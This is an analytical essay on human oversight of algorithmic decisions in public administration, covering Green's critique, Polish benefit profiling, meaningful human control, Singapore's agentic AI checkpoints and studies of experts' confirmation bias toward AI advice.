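Green argues more broadly that governments around the world have adopted a safeguard that does not work. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American software. Criminal courts use one kind to score risk, and officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the other to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. He found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following up academic and news articles, so the collection is broad but not representative.

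Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green finds three expectations in them: reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

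Green's finding that people cannot do these things comes from his review of other research, not from the 41 documents. Most of that research, he says, suggests that people are poor at judging an algorithm's output and tend to override it in the wrong cases. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also takes up Bainbridge's objection and argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one's own.

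Some of his evidence shows that reviewers don't always approve what the software recommends. American judges often depart from the risk scores they receive, typically by detaining defendants whom the software recommended for release. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges clearly control the outcome in the sense that they change it, but they don't seem to be catching the software's mistakes.

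The risks of disagreeing may explain part of the difference from Poland. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the public may hear about it, whereas few people will learn that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who worries about this has a reason to override only in favor of detention. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it suggests that making overrides easy is not enough to ensure that judges use them well.

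Critics who complain that overrides usually make decisions worse, and also that paperwork discourages overrides, face a difficulty. If the first complaint is right, a rule that discourages overrides is useful. Both complaints can be true of different workplaces, or of the same one if the paperwork discourages careful reviewers as much as careless ones. But a critic who makes both has to say which problem a given office has.

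The Allegheny tool further complicates this view. The county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which is at least as demanding as the Polish rule. Yet an evaluation cited by Green found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Green mentions this briefly and sets it against other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. His review gives good reason to doubt that reviewers will catch errors merely because a policy requires it, but the Allegheny result shows that some do, even when disagreeing takes effort.

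### Oversight as a reason to adopt a bad system

Green also argues that these policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency with doubts about a tool can adopt it anyway, on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. If the person cannot catch them, the policy has removed an objection to the tool without making it safer.

He illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that such a tool is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs a safeguard that works.

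Austria's public employment service defended its profiling algorithm in a similar way. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it described the result as only a "second opinion" that a person had to review. Green argues that this lets an agency take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

These examples show that officials use human oversight to defend systems that people distrust. It is harder to establish whether they would otherwise have abandoned the systems. A court that could not rely on judges' discretion might have banned COMPAS scores from sentencing or allowed them with some other reassurance. Green concludes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify it publicly, with evidence that the planned oversight works.

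### Good advice would also produce few overrides

The main reply to the critics is that a low override rate proves very little, because even a careful reviewer will rarely override software that is nearly always right.

Separate evidence indicates that the advice in Poland was poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the profiling algorithm did not meet basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the algorithm's designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions.

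Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents that show one of those assumptions. The Ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 20 per cent of people would fall into the first group, 60 per cent into the second and 20 per cent into the third. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than ten per cent of the unemployed, although nothing about those people had changed. The two versions could not both have suited their needs, so caseworkers who assessed need for themselves would have had grounds to reject many results under one version or the other.

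Official figures cited by AlgorithmWatch suggest that the formula missed its own targets, putting only 2 to 5 per cent of people in the first group and around 30 per cent in the third. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The government abolished the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the law behind it was unconstitutional on procedural grounds.

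Good advice therefore does not convincingly explain the Polish override rate. But nobody can say how many people ended up in the wrong group. The law required help "appropriate" to a person's "needs" and gave no test for either, so there was no agreed right answer to compare the results with.

In other systems, human review may be more than a formality. Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask what options and data reviewers have, whether they have enough time, and what accountability and liability they carry. The answers would show whether a real review was possible. If a file takes ten minutes to read and reviewers approve it in twenty seconds, they are not reading it, but a reviewer who spends the full ten minutes may still be looking only for reasons to agree.

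An agency could check whether a real review took place by giving a sample of approved cases to other staff who have not seen the recommendation. If they reach the same answers, and later events show those answers were right, the low override rate is reassuring. If they often reach different and better answers, the original reviewers were probably deferring to the software or sharing its mistakes. The agency could tell which by recording each reviewer's judgement before she sees the recommendation, because a shared mistake would already appear in that record.

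An agency could also plant wrong recommendations and count how many its reviewers catch, as long as it corrected the rest before they affected anyone. The planted errors would have to be rare, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were raised artificially. A gentler experiment would be to let reviewers override recommendations without a written justification for a few months. If they then overrode more often, the agency could check whether they were mostly right, which would mean the paperwork had been suppressing good judgement, or mostly wrong, which would mean it had been preventing mistakes.

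## The view that control belongs to institutions and system design

Before a caseworker sees a score, her agency has decided what the software predicts, which records it uses, what a low score leads to and how many files she must clear in a day. Some critics of human oversight conclude that control lies mainly in these earlier choices. In their view, an institution controls a system when it picks a suitable task, limits what the system can do, tests it together with the people who will review its output, and can withdraw it if it fails. They see approving individual cases as at most one part of this control. Crick, writing as an engineer, also argues that control belongs to the whole arrangement of people, rules and software, and that an override button does not supply it.

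### Tracking and tracing

The philosophical version of this view comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments and scholars agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which aims to supply one, argues that a person in the loop may still lack the information or options to influence what matters, for example if her only job is to press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a difference may not be in control if she misjudges what the system can do.

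Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to go, so her behaviour does not respond to a reason she accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people and machines together, so that the "process" includes the software, its user and the screen between them.

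Under their tracking condition, this combined system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They define "respond" by adapting Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. A system that tracks the right facts changes its answer when those facts change, but not when only the background does. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

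This test can detect false confirmation. Suppose a high fraud score seemed to confirm the suspicious benefits officer's doubts, but he would have refused the claim whether or not the claimant had misreported anything. Then he and the software together are not tracking the fact that matters, even if this claimant did misreport.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver who cannot drive safely at the moment of the crash is still responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. The responsible person can therefore be far away from the decision in time and place, but the same person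 must meet both requirements. The condition is not met if programmers know the system's limits but regard its use as somebody else's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

### One benefits claim

Suppose the law lets an office stop a benefit only if the claimant's usual monthly earnings are above a limit. A school cleaner's employer pays her late, so in one month she receives two months' wages. That month's pay is above the limit, but her usual earnings are below it.

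In one version of the case, the software compares the cleaner's payslips, spreads the late wages over two months and recommends that the benefit continue. It would have recommended stopping the benefit if she had really had a large pay rise, so the tracking condition is met. The supplier's engineers know that the software misreads handwritten payslips, but they leave all responsibility for its use to the office. The manager who bought it accepts responsibility but thinks it can read any payslip, and the supplier has given her no way to find out otherwise. The caseworker knows no more than the manager. The cleaner gets the right result, but the tracing condition fails because nobody who feels responsible could foresee the software's next mistake.

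In another version, the software takes each month's pay at face value and recommends stopping the benefit. The manager knows about this fault, accepts that claimants will rightly blame her, and has ordered a correction that will take three months. Meanwhile she keeps the software running, and a caseworker with no time to open payslips approves its recommendation. This case meets the tracing condition, because the outcome traces back to the manager, but it fails the tracking condition, because the software and the caseworker together do not respond to a reason that she accepts.

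The second verdict depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons to be those of operators, designers or legislators. They count both conditions as met when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, because the weapon does what the commander wants. By the same logic, the system would be under meaningful human control if the manager's reasons were the relevant ones and she was content to stop benefits wrongly because it saved money. They accept that control is necessary but not sufficient for a good system, so proving that an agency is in control doesn't prove that it treats claimants properly. Someone still has to decide which reasons the system should follow.

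The account has a practical advantage over simply demanding better reviewers, because an institution can also change the situations a system handles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a benefits office could send every claim with an irregular payslip to a caseworker before the software produces a recommendation.

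### What an agency would have to show first

Green, who found that reviewers cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them, proposes "institutional oversight." For high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in two stages before adopting it.

In the first stage the agency writes a report. It begins with "red lines", which are uses so unjust that no gain in accuracy would make them acceptable. Green includes police use of facial recognition among them. If the algorithm crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Discretion matters most when goals are vague or conflict and officials cannot sort the cases in advance. Trustworthiness depends on evidence rather than on whether staff like the tool. The agency needs tests on the actual task that show accurate and fair predictions, a sound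 way to measure the outcome, and access to the algorithm's code, training data and development history. Green combines the two considerations as follows.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

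Poland's profiling of the unemployed would fall in the top right cell because its legal test was vague and its formula unreliable, so caseworkers should have decided without it. Green is a critic of automation, but he thinks that too much human involvement in the bottom left cell could make decisions worse.

If people will work with the algorithm, the report must also include evidence that the two work well together and a plan to monitor them after adoption. For example, the agency might check overrides for racial disparities or look for signs that staff no longer feel responsible for their decisions.

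In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A department reports on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American "notice-and-comment" procedure. Under this procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them, and courts often check whether it did.

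The second stage helps answer whose reasons count, a question that tracking leaves open, because an elected council has a better claim to decide this than a software supplier. The first stage shifts the burden of proof to the agency, since Green would presume that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. Several of the existing policies he reviewed required tests of an algorithm's accuracy and fairness, but none required testing the algorithm together with its users before deployment.

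### Testing the reviewer and the software together

Green would start with online experiments on laypeople, which are quick and put no claimant at risk, to find where people and the algorithm work poorly together and to try remedies. Practitioners would then use the algorithm in a laboratory. The agency could adopt it only if the results suggested that it improves human decisions and that people can carry out the oversight the agency has planned.

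A system can meet one of those two requirements and fail the other. Suppose an agency has 1,000 old claims for which it knows the right answer. Its caseworkers get 800 right unaided, and the software alone gets 900 right. When the caseworkers use the software, they correct 30 of its 100 mistakes but overturn 50 of its correct answers, so they get 880 right. The software has raised the caseworkers' accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent. But their overrides added more errors than they removed, so the agency could not honestly call them a safeguard.

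The same test could reveal false confirmation if the agency compared the caseworkers' unaided answers with the software's. Suppose the caseworkers, working unaided, had made the same mistake in 60 of the 100 claims that the software got wrong, and that with the software they corrected 2 of those 60 and 28 of the other 40. They would then be catching 70 per cent of the software's mistakes when their own view had differed, and about 3 per cent when they had made the same mistake. The overall figure of 30 per cent does not show this difference, and a manager who saw only that figure might send all the caseworkers on a course about automation bias. Green does not ask for such a breakdown, but an agency that already had the unaided answers could produce it with little extra work.

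Caseworkers in a laboratory have no clients waiting and know they are being studied, so they may check more carefully than they would at work. Green notes that responses to an algorithm depend on local details and that judges' use of algorithms can change over time, so he wants monitoring to continue after adoption.

### Singapore's checkpoints for AI agents

A caseworker who receives an AI recommendation has one decision to review. AI agents, by contrast, plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, such as searching a database and then making a payment, and a person who had to approve every step would save little time by using one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) addressed this problem in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale,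 and advises organisations to choose checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person's approval.

It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law, and for irreversible ones, such as sending a message, making a payment or permanently deleting data. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount. An agent in a benefits office might collect payslips and draft a decision unsupervised, but stop before sending the cleaner a letter.

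Much of the control comes before any checkpoint. IMDA asks organisations to consider how much error a task can tolerate, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and how easily someone could undo its actions. It says they should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a set procedure where possible, and have a way to take it offline. While the agent is running, they should use automated monitoring to detect anomalies, and after a serious alert they may need to halt the agent until a person has assessed the problem.

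In the framework, IMDA warns that reviewers remain prone to automation bias and alert fatigue. It wants organisations to train them to recognise common failures and to audit regularly whether their oversight works. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May 2026 update added guidance on monitoring override rates and response times. Neither measure would show whether the overrides were correct.

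Two parts of the January text fit poorly with substantive control. First, IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs or raw data. These suit a tired reviewer, but a request such as "Earnings above limit. Stop payment?" omits the payslip, the one document that would reveal the mistake. Second, the pre-deployment tests it lists examine only the agents, including whether they ask for approval when they should. Organisations check how well people handle those requests later, through audits, when the agent may already be stopping payments. Green's proposal is stronger on this point.

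The framework is also voluntary. In May an MP, Sylvia Lim, asked what would lead the government to replace it with enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In its reply, the digital ministry described the framework as guidance (MDDI, 2026). An opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no presents Singapore as a model but argues that Norway should go further and require organisations to document actual control, not just a person's presence.

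An organisation can take an agent offline only if its staff can still do the work. Baker McKenzie reports that the May update expanded on the risk that staff lose this ability, including the basic knowledge they need to carry out critical processes by hand when an agent fails. This extends Bainbridge's worry about operators to a whole organisation. A benefits office that has gone five years without caseworkers trained to assess earnings may keep a faulty system because it has no replacement.

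### The claimant's own hearing

If institutions move human judgement from individual cases into design and testing, a claimant may find that everyone with authority made their decisions before she applied. A cleaner whose benefit has stopped, for example, wants to tell somebody that her wages were paid late, and may not care how thoroughly the council debated the software.

Green takes this concern seriously. He cites the argument that doing justice to individuals requires human judgement in decisions involving ethics and context, as well as research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. He would leave decisions that need much discretion to people. But his table sorts decisions by kind, so an agency has to classify them before it sees individual cases. Checking earnings against a limit looks like arithmetic, so an agency could reasonably give it to the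 software. The cleaner's claim needed judgement only because of something she had not yet had a chance to explain. Public approval would not have helped her much either, since a council may well approve a system that works for nearly everyone, and few people are paid late.

The better reply is that an institution can build the hearing into the system. Crick argues that the same system that includes monitoring and technical intervention should also give affected people notice, reasons, a way to challenge the decision, and redress. An agency could then test its appeals as it tests its reviewers, by submitting objections it knows are justified and counting how many succeed. Appeals would also help the agency find faults. One complaint about late wages may look like bad luck, but ten should lead someone to check how the software reads payslips.

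This reply is convincing only if the hearing comes early enough. A cleaner who wins her appeal after four months has gone without the money all that time. The agency would protect her better if it kept paying her until her hearing and included that cost when deciding whether the software was worth having.

### When an agency tests software it already believes in

An agency that has spent two years and a large budget on fraud software will probably hope that it works. The agency also chooses the test cases, the measure of success and the people who run the test. Confirmation bias could then affect the evaluation, and a mistake there affects every claimant, whereas a prejudiced caseworker affects only the people whose files she handles.

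This can happen even if the agency is honest. Suppose it investigates 200 claims that the software flagged and finds overpayments in 60 of them. That 30 per cent success rate doesn't show that the software works, because the agency has tested only cases that fit its belief, much as Wason's students tried only numbers that fit their rule. To find out, it also needs to investigate unflagged claims just as thoroughly. If 30 per cent of those contain overpayments too, the software does no better than picking claims at random. The Polish ministry's formula shows that the danger is real.

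Green's proposal offers some protection. The agency has to present its evidence before adoption, when less money and pride are at stake, and people outside the agency can read the report and refuse approval. Under IMDA's framework, by contrast, the organisation that wants to deploy an agent decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

Even so, under Green's scheme the agency writes the report, and councillors may lack the expertise to notice that the report omits the unflagged claims. They may also want the software to succeed, especially if they campaigned against benefit fraud. An agency could reduce these risks by letting an outside body choose the test cases and by publishing in advance what result would make it abandon the software. A claimants' organisation would be a good choice to help choose the cases, because it would have a strong reason to include people such as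 a cleaner whose wages were paid late.

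## Do experts favour advice that agrees with them?

The dispute about human oversight depends partly on how experts treat the software's advice. If they accept only advice that matches their own opinion, they aren't approving it automatically, since they overrule the software whenever they disagree with it. But they also miss its errors when they have made the same ones.

Studies of police officers, psychologists, physicians and pathologists have mostly found that experts are more favourable to AI advice when it agrees with them. This can be reasonable, because agreement between independent judges is good evidence that they are right. Most of the studies can't show whether experts favour agreement more than they should.

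### Dutch police officers and escape routes

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of up to three crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The suspects had fled, and the officer had to choose one of two locations to help close off the area. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations. The officers completed 294 cases in total.

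The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location they would normally prefer. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so the location near the motorway counted as congruent. In each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the software recommended the congruent location or the other one. They also randomly chose whether the officer saw a short explanation, which had no detectable effect on trust.

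Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.3 for advice that agreed with them. For advice that disagreed, the average was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The overall gap was about 0.4 points, which would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003).

In the study by Selten and colleagues, officers trusted AI advice that went against their professional judgement somewhat less than advice that confirmed it, but their average trust in it was still above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Selten and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

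An imbalance between the groups may explain part of the gap in trust in the advice. Among officers who saw no explanation, those with congruent advice trusted the advice about 0.5 points more, but they also reported more trust in technology generally (5.6 versus 5.0). Among those who saw an explanation, general trust in technology was nearly equal, and the gap in trust in the advice was only about 0.3 points. Selten and colleagues doubt that the imbalance mattered much and suggest that the advice itself may have changed how officers felt about technology.

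A different weakness probably made the effect look smaller than it was. The researchers used the interviews to decide which advice counted as congruent, and did not ask each officer for a first judgement. An officer who expected the robbers to head for the neighbouring town would have disagreed with the "congruent" advice. Officers rated how well the advice matched their professional judgement on a seven-point scale, and congruent advice scored only about one point higher than incongruent advice, so many officers were probably in the wrong group.

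The study also provides much more evidence about trust than about decisions. The published results do not compare how often officers followed congruent and incongruent advice. The researchers estimated that each extra point of trust raised the odds of following a recommendation by about 28 per cent, so a gap of 0.4 points would correspond to a difference of only about two percentage points in how often officers followed the advice. The true difference could be larger, because an officer may reject advice for reasons that a trust rating does not capture. Some officers chose a location without any advice. Their choices would show what officers do unaided, but the researchers left this group out because they could not use it to test their hypotheses.

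People can also follow advice that they rate poorly. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American private investors to rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI system that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then rank them again. Investors who started further from the AI's ranking thought its advice less correct, yet they moved further towards it. They also had further to move, and when Rahman and colleagues measured movement as a share of the distance available, they found moderate evidence that this share did not depend on where people started. The investors thought less of advice that contradicted them but seem to have given it about as much weight as other advice. They had up to ten minutes to argue with the AI, so police officers who receive a single recommendation may behave differently.

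### Psychologists and stereotypes

Unlike the police researchers, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, compared the advice with each participant's own initial diagnosis. The participants were mental health professionals and psychology students who knew how to triage patients, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. After they made a diagnosis, a mock AI system gave a recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Participants who reported more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them.

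A psychologist can accept a recommendation that matches her decision without changing her mind, so it is unsurprising that people accept matching advice more often. The finding about expertise is more informative but ambiguous, because a real expert has good reason to give less weight to a system that contradicts her. These participants rated their own expertise, and their scepticism was justified only if they were right more often than the other participants.

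Officials may also follow an algorithm mainly when it fits a stereotype they already hold, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). According to Selten and colleagues, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment showed that people were more likely to trust AI recommendations that fitted existing stereotypes. Selten and colleagues do not say whether the result has been replicated, and without a replication it is only suggestive. If the result holds, a high fraud score would most easily persuade a benefits officer about the claimants he was already inclined to distrust.

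### Pathologists and shared mistakes

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far experts moved towards the advice and how confident they were in each of their own estimates. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images unaided, then did so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was real, and it was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

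To study false confirmation, the researchers first selected the 216 cases in which the participant's final answer was more than five percentage points from the truth and the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer were all too high or all too low. In these cases, each extra percentage point between the first estimate and the AI's was associated with a gap about 0.6 points larger between the AI's estimate and the final answer.

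This would happen even if pathologists had no preference for advice that agreed with them. Suppose a pathologist always moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice. If the AI's figure is 10 points from hers, she finishes 6 points from it, and if it is 30 points away, she finishes 18 points from it. Her final distance from the advice grows by 0.6 points for every point of initial distance, even though she gives both recommendations the same weight. Rosbach and colleagues concede that a fixed weight on advice could produce their first result. They also found a similar relationship (0.52) among final answers within five points of the truth, so it is not specific to shared mistakes.

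They therefore ran a second test on cases in which both the first and final estimates were more than five points off, separating those with congruent advice (78) from those with incongruent advice (139). For each group, they used a statistical model to estimate how much the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate contributed to the final estimate.

| | Congruent advice | Incongruent advice |
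|---|---|---|
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average weight on advice (the 0 to 1 measure) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

If pathologists gave advice a fixed weight, the AI's estimate should count about equally in both groups. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the difference between 0.60 and 0.43 to confirmation bias. But the standard errors of these figures, which indicate how far each is likely to be off by chance, are 0.17 and 0.06. The difference of 0.17 therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.18 and could easily be due to chance. The congruent figure is especially uncertain because the pathologist's and the AI's estimates are so close in these cases that it is hard to tell which one influenced the final answer. On the simpler measure of weight on advice, the gap is only 0.06.

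The way the researchers selected cases could also make pathologists appear to give incongruent advice less weight, even if they treated it the same as congruent advice. Suppose the true figure is 25 per cent, a pathologist first estimates 45, and the AI correctly displays 25. If she moves all the way to 25, her final answer is right and the case drops out of the analysis, but if she moves only to 35, her answer is wrong and the case stays in. The analysis therefore loses some of the cases in which pathologists followed incongruent advice most closely. It does not lose the equivalent congruent cases, because the researchers included congruent advice only if it was wrong, and someone who follows wrong advice closely usually ends up wrong too.

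Even if the pathologists did give less weight to figures far from their own estimates, this need not be a bias. The software could highlight every cell it had counted as tumour, so a pathologist who looked into a surprising figure might have seen that the software had counted the wrong cells. The software was also unreliable on about half of the images, and such figures were more likely to come from those images, so it would make sense to give them less weight.

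The difference in confidence is larger, and the extra confidence was misplaced in these cases because every final answer was wrong. But the pathologists could not have known that, because researchers selected the cases for being wrong only afterwards. Testing whether the pathologists were overconfident would require looking at all the cases in which the AI agreed with them, including those in which both were right.

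The study shows that false confirmation can happen to experienced people using a real system, and that they can feel fairly sure of the result. It is much weaker evidence that they gave agreeing advice more weight than it deserved.

### Ten seconds per image

For half of the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe.

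The researchers concluded instead that time pressure had reduced confirmation bias. Without the countdown, each extra point of difference between a participant's first estimate and the AI's was associated with an extra 0.65 points of difference between the AI's estimate and the participant's final answer. With the countdown, the figure fell to 0.56. Participants also relied more on the AI when hurried, as their average weight on advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their confidence hardly changed.

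These two findings may reflect the same effect. A pathologist who always moves 35 per cent of the way towards the advice produces a figure of 0.65, and one who always moves 44 per cent produces 0.56. If hurried pathologists gave more weight to all advice, the figure would fall without any change in their preference for agreement. Rosbach and colleagues similarly suggest that automation bias may take over when time is short. They did not compare congruent and incongruent advice separately for the hurried and unhurried estimates, so nobody knows whether the preference itself weakened.

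A pathologist who defers to the software because she has only ten seconds is no better at catching its errors than one who defers because its advice matches her own judgement, so this result is not reassuring. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting, so pathologists there can decide which ones deserve more time.

### When agreement is good evidence

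Suppose a pathologist has to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test. She is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. How likely they are to be right when they agree depends on how often they make the same mistakes. The table compares independent errors with errors that coincide in 15 cases out of 100.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
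|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the pathologist right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |

If their errors are independent, the pathologist and the AI agree in 62 cases and are right in 56 of them, so their shared answer is about 90 per cent likely to be right. In that case, she is reasoning well if she becomes much more confident when the AI agrees with her. If their errors overlap, they agree in 80 cases and are right in 65 of them, or about 81 per cent. That is barely better than the AI alone, so the AI's agreement should reassure her much less.

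When a pathologist and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and the AI is right in 24 of those (63 per cent). If their errors overlap more, they disagree in 20 cases, and the AI is right in 15 (75 per cent). Either way, a pathologist who always accepts the AI's answer will be right in 80 cases out of 100, compared with 70 if she always keeps her own.

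She could do better than always following the AI if she could tell which disagreements she is right about. At least one of them is right in 94 cases if their errors are independent, and in 85 if their errors overlap. The 70 per cent figure is also an average. On an easy sample she may be 95 per cent sure with good reason, and then she should keep her answer, but she can't justify keeping it every time just because it is hers.

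Favouring agreement is therefore sometimes a bias and sometimes sound reasoning. It is a bias if an expert treats the AI's agreement as independent when she has reason to know that it tends to make the same mistakes she does, or if she dismisses its disagreement without considering how often it is right. People do seem to neglect this kind of overlap. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) as finding that people trusted a consensus even when the agreeing opinions were redundant, and discounted independent opinions that conflicted.

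Rosbach and colleagues took their definition of false confirmation from Rikard Rosenbacke's *Errors in Physician-AI Collaboration* (2024), in which medical professionals used an AI system to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. According to Rosbach and colleagues, almost none of the physicians changed a wrong decision when the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study.

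This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because a reviewer with no bias towards her own view can have a similar record. Suppose a pathologist sides with the AI whenever they disagree, but her errors overlap with the AI's. She makes 20 errors in 100 cases, 15 where both were initially wrong and 5 where only the AI was. Three quarters of her errors are then false confirmations, although she has never preferred her own answer. If her errors were independent of the AI's, the share would be 6 out of 20. Rosenbacke's figure may therefore mainly reflect physicians and software making the same mistakes.

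That would still be a serious problem, arguably a worse one, because training physicians to take disagreement more seriously would not have caught those errors. But the figure does not show how many of the physicians would have reconsidered without the software, so it cannot establish whether the software did any harm.

Agencies may also be tempted to buy software that shares their staff's mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI system that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one that made different errors. This is partly inevitable, since a system that errs on the same cases as people will match their answers more often. But if a hospital chose between two products by asking its pathologists which one they agreed with, it would tend to buy the one that would catch fewer of their mistakes.

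### Confidence after agreement and disagreement

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues studied laypeople, but they recorded what each person thought before and after the advice. The 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a scripted AI recommendation, and then chose and rated again. The recommendation confirmed four of each person's choices and contradicted the other four. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a human-like voice had more influence than a machine-like one, and found no difference.

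Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues admit that automation bias alone could explain this difference. It could also arise because advice that agrees with a diagnosis gives no reason to change it. If anything, participants don't seem very attached to their own diagnoses, since they changed them nearly half the time when the AI disagreed.

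The researchers' main evidence for confirmation bias is the change in confidence. It rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. They argue that someone who took both kinds of evidence equally seriously would lose about as much confidence from disagreement as she gained from agreement.

This overlooks her option of switching to the AI's answer. The pathologist who is right 70 per cent of the time should become about 90 per cent confident if an AI with independent errors agrees with her. If it disagrees, she should adopt its answer and be about 63 per cent confident in that. Her confidence therefore rises by 20 points after agreement and falls by 7 after disagreement, without any bias. If their errors overlapped, it would rise by 11 points after agreement and by 5 after disagreement. A large rise after agreement and a small change after disagreement are about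 what sound reasoning predicts for people who switch.

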